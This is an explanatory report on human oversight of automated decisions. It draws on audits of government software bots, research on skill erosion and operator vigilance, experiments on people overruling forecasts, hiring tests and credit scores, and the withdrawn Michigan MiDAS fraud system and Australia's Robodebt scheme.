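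#### GSA's missing evidence

GSA reported in 2020 that more than 70 bots saved over 240,000 hours a year. That is roughly 3,400 hours per bot, or more than one and a half full-time jobs, while HUD's seven working bots averaged 145 hours each. A bot that handles enough work can save 3,400 hours, but GSA's inspector general found in November 2023 that the agency had not checked the hours with the people who used the bots or tracked what the bots cost. GSA has since fixed these problems, according to GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026).

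Nine months before that audit, HUD OIG had already cited GSA's falsely precise savings figures as a sign of what a well-run programme could achieve, though it noted that it hadn't tested them.

A second audit looked at whether anyone was supervising GSA's bots. GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) compares the agency's written policy with what staff did:

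| Control in the policy | Practice |
|---|---|
| Monitoring to alert managers if a bot handled more data than authorised | GSA never developed it |
| Weekly log reviews by the staff who ran each bot | The staff had no access to the logs |
| A yearly review of each bot before approving its continued use | GSA did not complete the reviews |

Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements weren't realistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA removed all three from the policy. This probably made little difference to the bots, because nobody had been carrying out the controls, and it at least stopped the policy from implying that someone was. But GSA could also have given the staff access to the logs. The auditors criticised GSA for dropping requirements as they found violations, without first assessing which controls the bots needed.

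GSA OIG also warned that a bot can change thousands of records before anyone notices a mistake. GSA replied that its controls made it technically impossible for a bot to erroneously delete thousands of records unnoticed, and that a bot can't delete or overwrite data unless someone has programmed it to. This reasonably answers the fear that a bot will act outside its programming, but it is less convincing for the invoice bot, which follows its programming exactly and enters every total in the wrong box.

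GSA was also slow to remove people's access to retired bots. It had assigned 56 people to run the 24 bots it later retired, and 55 of them still had access more than 14 days after the retirement. Seven kept access for almost ten months to a bot that handled personal data in the same category as social security numbers. GSA argued that its rules only required someone to notify the account managers within 14 days, but agreed that its practice should improve. The audit showed weak supervision, but GSA OIG didn't report that anyone had misused the access or that a bot had damaged any records.

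### Five problems and fourteen controls

Private firms rarely publish audits like these. The best substitute is a set of interviews by Marc Eulerich, Nathan Waddoups, Martin Wagener and David Wood for *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation* (2024). They spoke to auditors, IT specialists and others who worked with bots, some of them at very large American companies. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* lists the five challenges they identified:

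- Firms use bots as a "Band-Aid" for systems that they ought to repair or replace.
- Bots are so easy to set up that staff can introduce them without proper oversight, which creates security risks.
- Firms underestimate the full cost, including maintenance and security.
- Firms struggle to balance central control with letting departments build their own bots.
- Employees forget how to do the work by hand.

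HUD had at least the first four. One office spent more than a year working on a bot to email grant recipients, then decided the bot was no better than the office's existing mail merge. The department had also considered letting each office build its own bots with limited oversight, although its IT office had lost track of the few bots the department had.

Like the Chicago Fed's interviews, the two government audits don't give a rate, and auditors may be more inclined than most people to see missing controls. Still, the audits found much the same things, even though they were done separately and for other purposes.

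The same four researchers then drew up a list of 14 controls and asked professionals at various organisations for feedback on it. Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation*, fit the list into a widely used American framework for internal control. The controls fall into four groups:

| Area | Controls |
|---|---|
| Deciding to use a bot | Check whether existing software or another bot could do the work; apply normal IT rules; use competent developers; identify bots that matter to internal controls |
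| Access | Restrict who can see or edit the bot's code; enforce password and security policies |
| Changes | Keep an inventory of unattended bots; approve changes formally; restrict who can put them into use |
| Operation | Monitor the servers; handle incidents; log departures from the schedule; back up the bots |

Several of these would have helped at HUD, starting with the inventory. A department can't supervise its bots if it believes it has 14 when it has seven.

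Most of the controls concern approving the bot, much as European trading rules require someone to authorise an algorithm before release. They barely cover which of its actions need a person's approval once it is running. The list also does not separately require firms to check a sample of the bot's work for errors, so a firm could comply with all 14 controls without knowing its bots' error rate. The Chinese laboratory group Kingmed made thousands of such checks before it let software release a report. The researchers did not compare losses at firms with and without the controls, so the evidence for the list is that professionals found it sensible.

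### The accountants who forgot how to do the work

The fifth challenge, lost knowledge, is hard to observe while the software is running. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues came across a Finnish company that had just switched its software off, and described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). After more interviews, they published a fuller account in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The software was a specialised accounting package, not an RPA bot, but it took over a clerk's task in much the same way.

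The company had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units kept the accounts of other firms. Part of the work was tracking fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. In the first year the accountant might write off €20,000 in the client's accounts but deduct only €15,000 on the tax return, leaving €5,000 to deduct later. Someone has to track such differences for years for all the client's assets. The rules change often, and the official guidance is little practical help.

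In 2008 the company bought software to do this. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a method, and the software calculated the rest. It produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form, updated itself when the law changed, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

#### Approval without checking

The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports and were supposed to check them. They may have done so at first, but the software was never wrong as far as they could tell, and questions from the tax office became rare. One accountant recalled that when a question arrived, she copied the software's suggested answer into the reply. The team leader said that if the software showed how to report something, "we would not start to question that".

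This was an unusual kind of nominal sign-off. Unlike the foreclosure signers at GMAC Mortgage, who had no time to check their documents, the accountants had more time than before but gradually lost the knowledge they needed. They could see an explanation of the software's calculations by pressing a key, but they rarely did. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature even encouraged the accountants to rely on the software, because they knew they could get an explanation if they ever needed one.

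As a precaution, the company had appointed one accountant as the software's "key user", who went to outside training and taught the others. Outside courses were optional for everyone else, and one accountant admitted that she often stopped listening during the internal sessions because the software would handle any new rule.

#### The loop

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a feedback loop. People can make a burdensome task easier by becoming good at it, which takes years of attentive practice, or by giving it to software, which works at once. At this company, relying on the software had no visible drawbacks, so the accountants became complacent and paid less attention. As a result, they forgot what they knew or never learned it. This made the task harder to do by hand, which gave them another reason to rely on the software.

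A second feedback loop involved the managers. Because the software freed up time and the unit performed better, they saw no reason to insist on training, and the accountants' skills declined further.

Laboratory experiments have found similar complacency in people who monitor reliable machines. Here, unlike in those experiments, nobody noticed for years. The company used the software for seven years according to the 2023 account, or for more than a decade according to the 2018 account.

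#### Switching it off

In 2015 senior managers decided to run all the accounting on one system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They asked for some of the old features but couldn't say which ones they needed, because they no longer knew everything the software had been doing. One accountant recalled that the people in charge of the change had left out a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the one that recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns. The key user, unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards.

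Nothing seemed wrong for months, until the tax office and clients began to ask why balance sheets didn't match. The accountants hadn't realised they had to record the differences, so nobody had. By the 2018 account, the gap covered two years. The company had to hire consultants from the old software's maker to reconstruct the figures, and one accountant believed it would otherwise have faced penalties.

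The error came from the managers' assumption that their accountants could still do the work, not from the software. The assumption seemed reasonable because the accountants had been approving the reports throughout. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, once asked an accountant where some numbers came from, and the accountant said they came from the software's report.

#### Relearning

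The accountants had lost skills because of the software, and they recovered them mostly by studying it. They could still open old client records in it, so they compared its figures with their own to work out its method. They also read the tax rules and the manual, and solved difficult cases together. The company held workshops, sent them to chamber of commerce courses, and this time made attendance compulsory. It also had them write down what they learned. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

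The two studies cover a single company and draw on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost skills themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, and some had never done the work without the software, so they had never learned the skill. Other studies of office software have had mixed results, and at least one found no loss of skill. Four practitioners at two other accounting companies found the explanation convincing, which makes it more plausible but doesn't show how often skill loss happens.

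The case shows that the cost rule omits a benefit of checking: people who check stay in practice, which matters if the software fails or the firm replaces it. By the rule, the accountants were right to stop, because checking prevents very little loss if the software is almost never wrong. Working out a few clients' assets by hand every year would have preserved some of the skill and also tested the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not say how much practice would be enough.

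Once the accountants understood the work again, the company began adding functions to the new system to automate the more repetitive parts. It also told team leaders to stop answering every question themselves, so that the knowledge would spread through the team.

The team leader was frustrated that the company removed the old software without an equal replacement. He thought relearning the work might be "a good return to the roots" and said he could never undervalue know-how. But he wanted the work automated, because profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that doing fixed assets by hand used up nearly all the profit. This suggests he thought the software had been worth having, though he didn't say so outright. Neither study compares the hours the software saved with the cost of the recovery.

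## Experiments on people who supervise or overrule algorithms, 1993 to 2026

The Finnish accountants lost their skills in a way that the psychologist Bainbridge had described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 25 years before their company bought its software. The paper was mainly about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated whatever they could and left people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These were mostly watching the machine and taking over when it failed, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

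### Bainbridge's argument

People who take over from an automated system need skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has spent years watching a screen may repeatedly overshoot and overcorrect. The operator also steps in only when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who answers an alarm has to decide without that preparation.

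Experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people can't keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a firm installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has no good way of telling whether a particular decision is right. Similarly, a bank clerk who has to approve the output of a fraud model with 200 variables can judge only whether the answer looks plausible.

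Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Neither can prepare them for a fault nobody has imagined. Where stopping causes little loss, the machine should shut itself down. Its failures should also be obvious, because an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault, which keeps operators from noticing it until the controller can no longer compensate. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. Finance departments are unlikely to propose this spending, because the training is for rare events.

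This argument rested on a modest number of plant and laboratory studies, but it has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews case studies from three fields and concludes that the same problems persist, although the technology has become faster and more reliable. It adds a newer example from cloud computing, where cheap computing resources can make systems less dependable if developers bypass company procedures to use them.

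### Laboratory tests

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured something very close to the catch rate in the cost rule. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software monitored the engines. The software sometimes missed a fault, and the participants were supposed to catch it. They caught about 33% of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing. People who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all of them, so a firm that tests its reviewers on a single task will probably overestimate how many errors they catch when they have other work to do.

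Another experiment, in 1995, tested how well people take over when an automated system fails. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then had to continue without it. Those who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide. Participants kept better track if they had retained some control while the system was working.

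In 2014, researchers combined the results of 18 such experiments. They ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and correlated the ranking with people's performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down. In five of the nine experiments that included a breakdown, people coped worse with it if they had previously had more automation.

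The trade-off was steepest where software went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the experiments that included this step, the averages were 0.68 and −0.90, though only two of those experiments included a breakdown. An accounts office could stay on the safer side of this step by having its software show the invoice, the order and the delivery note side by side and letting the clerk choose. Software that proposes "pay" and waits for a click would already be choosing the action.

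These averages come from rankings, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. A firm can't use them to judge whether better work on 999 ordinary days makes up for worse work on the day of the breakdown. Most of the experiments used students who had just learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about the levels of automation apply here too, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

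### Sales forecasts

Most office software doesn't fail so obviously. It gives an answer, which a person may change. With sales forecasts, a company can fairly easily check whether the change improved accuracy, because it can record the software's figure and the person's figure and compare both with the number of units sold.

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies: a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Staff often changed the forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the food manufacturer's staff changed 91% of them, and that the pharmaceutical company spent about 80 working hours a month in meetings to discuss them.

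At the three manufacturers the changes helped on average, cutting the error by 3.6 percentage points. The average hides a large difference between raising a forecast and lowering it, which Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, report in detail:

| Manufacturers' change | Software's average error | Error after the change | Changes in the wrong direction |
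|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the forecast | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Lowered the forecast | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |

If the companies had allowed only downward changes, the average gain across all the forecasts that staff wanted to change would have been about 9 points instead of 3.6. The typical upward change helped a little, with the median error falling from 20.2% to 17.6%, but a minority that were far too large did the damage. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which forecasters easily pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

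Small changes were mostly not worth making. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast by less than the typical amount, they had the direction right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 74% for larger increases. People tend to make a large change only when they have good information, because a manager may ask about it later. Some of the small changes seemed meant mainly to show that the forecaster was still doing the job.

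Upward changes by the retailer's staff raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock the shop needed to avoid running out, which should be higher than expected sales, and they called both numbers "forecasts". In those cases, the study measured their error against sales, which they weren't trying to predict. However, colleagues who used the figures could also have mistaken them for sales forecasts.

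### Hiring tests

An employer usually can't compare the applicants it hired with those it rejected, because it never learns how the rejected ones would have done. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could ignore it.

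The firms introduced the hiring test at different sites at different times, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days and the first weeks were paid training.

The economists measured overrides by counting each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job, then dividing by the largest number possible with that group of applicants. This override rate averaged 22%. Their data from after the test was introduced covered about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. Managers with override rates one standard deviation above the average hired workers who stayed 6 to 7% less time. The test also helped less at sites where managers overruled it more. At a site with an override rate one standard deviation above the average, it lengthened jobs by only about 9%.

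The study did not randomly assign discretion to managers, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The data also didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held.

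Managers passed over some applicants one month and hired them later. Those the test had rated yellow or green stayed 12 to 14% longer than the red applicants the manager had first preferred. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows preferred to them, but that estimate was too imprecise to mean much. The managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers. In the six firms that measured output per hour, managers who overruled the test more often didn't hire more productive people.

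### Stocking shops and giving credit

For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha ran a randomized experiment with a chain of car-parts shops whose software recommended which products to remove from which shops. The company's merchants, who choose the stock, could keep a product anyway. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the shops concerned and the merchants in the other 85%, so the same product was on both sides of the comparison.

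The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The gain on each growing product was roughly three times the loss on each mature or declining one, though there were far fewer growing products. The overrides probably helped with growing products because the software had little sales history for new parts. A merchant who knows that a car model is popular and will soon be old enough to need repairs can predict sales that don't yet appear in the data.

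Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, found that lenders did better when they could adjust a credit score. The lenders used a credit-scoring company's software to make monthly credit decisions. The researchers gave a random half of them a slider to adjust the score, and the other half had to use the score unchanged. According to Sutherland's summary in *Technology is changing lending* (2021), late payments fell more and sales orders grew more after lenders departed from the recommended credit limit. Although access to the slider was random, the lenders chose when to use it, so the results for individual changes partly reflect which customers they chose.

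### What the person knew

It is tempting to conclude from these studies that people are good or bad at overruling software, but the same merchants were good at it for one kind of product and bad at it for another. The difference seems to depend mostly on whether they had information that the software lacked. Here is a plausible reading of each case:

| Decision | What the person could add | Result |
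|---|---|---|
| Lowering a sales forecast | News that a customer will order less | Large gain |
| Raising a sales forecast | News of a promotion, mixed with hopes for it | Loss on average |
| Keeping a new car part | Knowledge of demand before there are many sales | Gain |
| Keeping an old car part | Little that the sales history doesn't show | Loss |
| Hiring against a test | An impression from an interview | Loss |
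| Adjusting a credit score | Knowledge of the customer | Gain |

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loan officers at a company who see an AI model's recommendation before deciding on small-business loans. The officers added more profit when they used soft information, meaning facts that are hard to record in a database, such as how an owner explains a bad year. They added less when their own interests differed from the lender's.

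*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending, in which loans approved by an algorithm made 10.2% more profit than those approved by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on risky and complicated ones human decisions got much worse while the algorithm's hardly changed. This casts doubt on the assumption that hard cases need human judgment, which leads many firms to send their software's doubtful cases to people, as Freddie Mac did with mortgages marked "caution". An underwriter who gets a doubtful application with the same documents the software had is guessing with less data. The review is useful if the underwriter learns something the software didn't know, for example by telephoning the employer and finding out that the applicant is about to lose the job.

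People also need to share the firm's goals. The car-loan algorithm outperformed the underwriters by more near approval cutoffs where their interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, managers may have favoured people they liked, or honestly overrated their ability to judge people in interviews. Workers would leave early in either case, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

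A firm could respond by limiting how many overrides each manager may make, forcing managers to save them for their strongest cases. Hoffman and colleagues mention this option but warn that it might demoralise managers and would waste the knowledge that some of them have. They also expect discretion to be worth more in skilled jobs. A less drastic step is to record the reason for every override and check the outcome later. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

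### Can a machine be too good?

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that must choose whether a person or an AI makes a decision. The AI's choices are closer to what the firm wants. The person can learn more about the options, but only with effort, and will make that effort only if it is likely to matter. The danger is that the person won't make the effort, which Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares to falling asleep at the wheel.

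As a simplified example, suppose a reviewer who investigates a case catches 80% of the software's errors. The work is tedious, so the reviewer won't do it for less than $2 a case. The firm pays a $20 bonus for each error caught.

| Software correct | Expected bonus per case | Does the reviewer investigate? | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $4.80 | Yes | 94% |
| 90% | $1.60 | No | 90% |
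| 95% | $0.80 | No | 95% |

The firm gets better decisions from the software that is right 70% of the time than from the software that is right 90% of the time, because the reviewer pays attention only when using the less accurate software. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm that wants the person to make an effort will be more inclined to let the person decide, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and even to accept an AI that may be biased.

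Buying worse software is rarely the best remedy, though. If the firm in the example raises the bonus to $30, the reviewer will investigate the 90% software's cases too, since the expected bonus is now $2.40. Final accuracy rises to 98%, and the firm pays half as much in bonuses per case as with the 70% software. But a firm can pay for caught errors only if it can recognise them.

Bainbridge had already considered making the machine fail more often to keep operators alert, but thought this a mistake because operators would stop trusting it. Airport security instead uses software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of some bags and tells the screener afterwards that they were tests. Screeners see more "weapons" without the scanner becoming less reliable, and the airport learns how often screeners catch them.

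#### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job applications. Some recruiters received recommendations from a better AI and others from a worse one. Those with the better AI made less accurate assessments, spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept its recommendations. Those with the worse AI put in more effort and improved as they went along. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who presumably had more to contribute when they were paying attention.

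This fits the model well, but it is a single experiment, and the recruiters didn't have to work with the people they chose. The result also depends on the two AIs being fairly close in quality. Suppose the worse AI gets 25% of applications wrong and the recruiter catches 60% of its errors, so that 10% of the final assessments are wrong. A better AI that gets 15% wrong will produce a worse result only if the recruiter catches less than a third of its errors. One that gets 5% wrong will produce a better result even if the recruiter catches none. Firms therefore have more reason to worry about their reviewers when they are considering a small improvement in their software than when they are considering a large one.

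The same reasoning applies to whether review is worth paying for at all. In the cost rule, better software makes each review less valuable because it lowers the probability of an error. If reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors, the value of a review falls faster than the error rate. Cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% makes a review worth a tenth as much if reviewers stay equally attentive, but only a thirtieth as much if the share they catch falls from 60% to 20%.

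### People and AI together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in their meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The average again combines two opposite results. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, working together improved the result by a little under half a standard deviation. When the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse by slightly more than half a standard deviation. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing the AI's mistakes. The losses occurred mostly in decision-making tasks. Results were more promising in tasks where people created something, such as a text or a picture,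 but these provided only about a tenth of the evidence.

Adding a person did harm in the experiments where the software was at least as good as the person. This is a problem for approval rules because firms normally automate a decision when the software is at least as good as their staff. In most of the experiments, however, the person and the AI had the same material, so participants could not draw on knowing a customer or make a telephone call. Participants also usually saw the AI's answer to every case and gave their own, whereas few firms would have a person reconsider every decision after automating it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an approver who sees only payments above $10,000. The average results also leave out rare catastrophes. Reviewers who make everyday decisions slightly worse might still be worth having if they stop a mistaken payment of $900 million.

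How a firm asks people to use an AI may matter as much as whether it asks them. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu and colleagues with loan officers. Officers encouraged to question the AI's recommendations made more accurate and fairer decisions than those who accepted them automatically. This agrees with Dell'Acqua's finding that attention is in short supply, and a reminder costs a firm much less than using worse software. However, officers may stop heeding the reminder once they have read it many times, given how Citigroup's traders treated their warnings.

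### Green's objection to required oversight

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a human to oversee it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they do harm in two ways. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, for reasons similar to those Bainbridge gave. The policies also give the impression that someone is catching the errors, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms they should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the official overseeing the algorithm instead of the people who chose it.

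Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Stating that a human makes the final decision would no longer be enough. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case.

The foreclosure affidavits are a good example of the second harm, even though no algorithm made the decisions. Judges believed that an employee had checked each debt. If they had known that nobody had read the affidavits, they would have stopped accepting them long before 2010.

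The best reply to Green is that reviewers do more than raise average accuracy. Suppose a benefits agency's software stops a woman's payments because it has matched her with another person's income. The error doesn't show in the software's data, but she can explain it to an official in five minutes, if the official is allowed to listen and restore the payments. The field studies found that discretion helps in this situation, where the person has information that the model lacks. If the agency removed the official because reviewers do badly in experiments, it would lose its way of discovering such errors. An agency determined to use a bad algorithm might also do so without an oversight rule, and then nobody would have the power to stop it.

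That reply is convincing for an official who hears appeals. It is much less convincing for one who clicks "approve" on 300 cases a day while seeing only the software's answer, which is what many rules about a human in the loop amount to in practice. The evidence Green demands would distinguish the two at little expense. The agency could slip 100 cases with known errors into the official's queue and count how many the official corrects.

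## Automated decisions that were withdrawn, 2013 to 2026

Green worried that having an official check an algorithm makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad one. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software to accuse people of fraud without an official checking the accusations. It switched this function off less than two years later. Other organisations have since given up automated decisions or brought people back, though not always because the machine made mistakes.

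| Case | What people stopped doing | Main reason | Warning | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2013–15 | Deciding whether a claimant had committed fraud | Lower costs and faster processing | A lawyer and other staff objected | Staff review of all suspected fraud |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Asking employers and recipients about income | Recovering more overpayments | Legal advice in 2014 | A promise not to base debts on averaged income alone |
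| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Unclear | Fast growth | Price forecasts became less accurate | Nothing, because Zillow closed the business |
| Cigna, reported in 2023 | Reading patients' files before denying claims | Speed | Doctors complained about time limits on other reviews | Nothing known |
| Klarna, 2024–25 | Answering most customer chats | Lower costs | The chief executive saw lower quality | Some human agents |
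| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Answering some calls | An expected fall in calls | Calls rose | 45 jobs |

Of these organisations, only the Michigan agency has published an error rate.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began operating in October 2013, replacing a 30-year-old mainframe at a cost of about $44 million. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, the state's unemployment agency wanted to pay the right people, handle claims faster and save money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. The agency may not have needed all of those workers even without MiDAS. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012), published 14 months before the system began operating, attributed the layoffs to an improving economy.

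*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by claimants, describes how the software found fraud. The software compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had said. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire due in 10 days, or 14 for people who received paper letters. It treated a missing answer as proof of fraud, and did the same with certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant neither paid nor appealed within 30 days, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

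Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants who sued, stopped collecting benefits in 2013. She says she didn't see the questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account in 2014. In 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's e-mails and ignoring letters in her account. But people who no longer receive benefits have little reason to read such messages, so failing to respond is poor evidence of fraud.

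#### Error rates with and without staff

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, followed by referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

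Altogether the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases.

The gap between 85% and 44% may not be due to human involvement, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer. The figures also cover only people it penalised. The 22,589 cases therefore exclude anyone an investigator cleared, so they can't be used to calculate the share of wrong accusations that investigators caught. After a case had gone to an investigator, a fraud finding was still wrong nearly half the time.

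One likely reason is that staff used the same rules as the software, including the one that treated a failure to reply as fraud, and the same poor data. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count in which 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement concerned wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. Suppose a builder earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so an investigator who sees only the average will agree with the software that the builder earned money in every week of unemployment.

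Staff were also sometimes barely involved. In one plaintiff's case, records showed that the software moved through several stages within seconds, but the agency's witness said an examiner had made the finding.

Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. In others, the employer never supplied weekly wages, so the agency could no longer prove its case. The software was better at detecting overpayments than fraud because it couldn't judge intent. The agency could have let it calculate overpayments and required a person to approve every accusation of fraud. In Cahoo's case, the fraud finding raised the bill from $7,095 to $34,475.

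CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to have the software recommend decisions and an examiner review them. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. With a long queue of cases, many examiners would probably have agreed with the software because it was easier.

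#### How the agency changed course

*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a later ruling by the same court, describes the warnings. A lawyer who led the agency's policy group testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. The director switched off automatic findings around August 2015, after staff told her that the system found fraud too often. In September the US Labor Department told the agency that an automated system may not make these decisions. The director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

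Since August 2015, trained staff have had to review all potential fraud cases. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency also promised to make reasonable attempts to contact claimants and to obtain wage data that it could match to particular weeks. The wage data may have been the most important change, because without it a reviewer couldn't correct the averaging. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

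By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan (2024) reports a further settlement of $20 million. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court granted immunity to two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services also averaged people's income, on a much larger scale. In 2015 it began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010.

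Before Robodebt, officers checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which quotes the official inquiry's report. According to another passage from that report, reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, they contacted recipients, examined the file and used legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether someone owed money. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax records alone, without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.

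The tax office had only annual income figures, while benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and compared the average with what the recipient had reported. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and counts A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits.

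The department then asked her to prove that the figure was wrong. If she couldn't, she owed the money and possibly a 10% penalty. In terms of the cost rule, the department had cut its own cost of review by making the recipient do the work. This had some logic, because she knew which weeks she had worked. But she might have to track down payslips from an employer she had left five years earlier, a job that officers used to do using the department's legal powers.

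#### Warnings and the end of the scheme

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention the averaging or the legal problem. By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused it to improve how it dealt with recipients. In April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed.

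The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation and that another had misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman's investigation was independent, but it relied partly on what the officials chose to disclose.

In September 2019, Australia's Solicitor-General advised the government that parts of Robodebt's averaging process were unlawful. According to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme continued until November, and the government reduced the averaged debts to zero in 2020. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

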